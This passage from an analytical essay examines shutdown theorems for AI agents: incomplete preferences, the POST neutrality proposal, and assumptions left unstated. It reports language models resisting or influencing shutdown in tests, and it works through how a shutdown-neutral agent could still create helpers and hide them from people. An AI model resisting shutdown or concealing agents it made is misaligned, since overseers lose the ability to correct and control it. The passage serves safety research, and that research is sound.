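Several sets of assumptions may lead to the same bad behaviour, so removing one assumption can still leave that behaviour possible under another set. Cullen and colleagues answer that the main theorems about shutdown, including those of Soares and colleagues, Turner and colleagues, and Turner and Tadepalli, all assume complete preferences. If so, none of these theorems applies to an agent with incomplete preferences. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem seems not to apply either, because it assumes an agent that acts optimally for a single reward function learned in training.

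The claim is doubtful for Turner and Tadepalli, whose theorem concerns decision rules rather than preferences. Suppose the earlier machine, with a dial from 1 to 6, turns itself off with probability 0.6 and enters the room with probability 0.4 when set to 1, and that every other setting reverses these probabilities. By the behavioural definition, this machine has no preference between the two options, because it chooses at random. It is still retargetable, and five of the six settings favour the room.

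A defender can correctly reply that a fully neutral agent would choose each length with probability 0.5 whatever the dial showed, so no setting would favour either length. But this means that POST blocks the theorem by making the choice of length insensitive to the dial, and that incompleteness alone would not have blocked it.

AI models may also resist shutdown for a reason that no theorem describes. The models that Palisade Research tested may have kept working because training gave them a habit of finishing tasks. An agent could be neutral about its lifetime in every deliberate choice and still keep working from habit. Defenders of neutrality could fairly answer that any proposal has this problem, and that habits are easier to find in testing than a plan to resist.

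### Assumptions that nobody listed

Some of a theorem's assumptions may be in the description of its setting instead of its list of conditions. The First Theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering with the button, because the three actions differ only in how likely people are to press it. Thornley noticed this and wrote the Third Theorem partly to deal with it. His framework also assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action when it prefers another available one, which might not be true of a language model that behaves inconsistently.

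An overlooked assumption in a theorem about danger means that the danger is less general than it seemed, but in a theorem about safety it can lead people to rely on a protection they don't have. In POST, for example, the length of a trajectory is the time until this particular agent shuts down, so POST does not cover other agents it may have created. In the discussion below *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal accepted that a POST agent would create helpers if this looked good enough at every possible length, but gave two reasons for optimism. The first was that the easiest helpers to make are exact copies, which would be neutral too. The second was that a neutral agent won't give anything up to avoid early shutdown, so it won't give anything up to keep its helpers secret, and people should notice them.

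The point about copies is good, but the point about secrecy leaves out a possible motive. Suppose a helper adds 2 points to the agent's score at every length, and people will switch the helper off if they find it. If hiding the helper lowers the score by 1 point, a hidden helper still adds 1 point at every length. Under Neutrality, the agent then prefers to hide the helper, even though it doesn't care about its own shutdown.

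### Forecasts and guides

A theorem is weaker as a forecast if it depends on an assumption that is false of the systems in question, or if nobody knows whether the assumption is true, but it can still guide design. If future systems had gaps exactly where POST requires them, the Second and Third Theorems could not be used to predict how those systems would behave. The theorems would still give developers a reason to avoid any further training that might fill those gaps.

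A theorem's assumptions are useful for design only if they describe something a designer can change. Some describe features of the agent, such as its patience or whether it cares about outcomes or its own actions. Others weaken the forecast while giving designers very little guidance. One of the counting results changed when a modeller split shutdown into nine states, but changing the model this way doesn't make the machine safer. Equal weighting of permuted variants expresses the theorist's ignorance about goals. Developers can try to make good goals more likely, but the theorem doesn't show how.

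Almost any competent agent will at least roughly satisfy conditions such as Better Chances, so assuming them hardly weakens a theorem as a forecast. For the same reason, designing an agent to violate them is not a promising way to make it safer.

Someone who answers a doubt about completeness by saying that the theorem was only meant to guide designers can no longer use it to predict that AI systems will resist shutdown, and needs other evidence for that prediction. The October tests provide some for four language models. Before any extra training, the models nearly always chose the same one of two lengths, and they gave something up to influence shutdown in 81% to 99% of answers. We can infer from these results, without the Second Theorem, that these models have preferences about when they shut down, at least in written scenarios that award higher scores for running longer.
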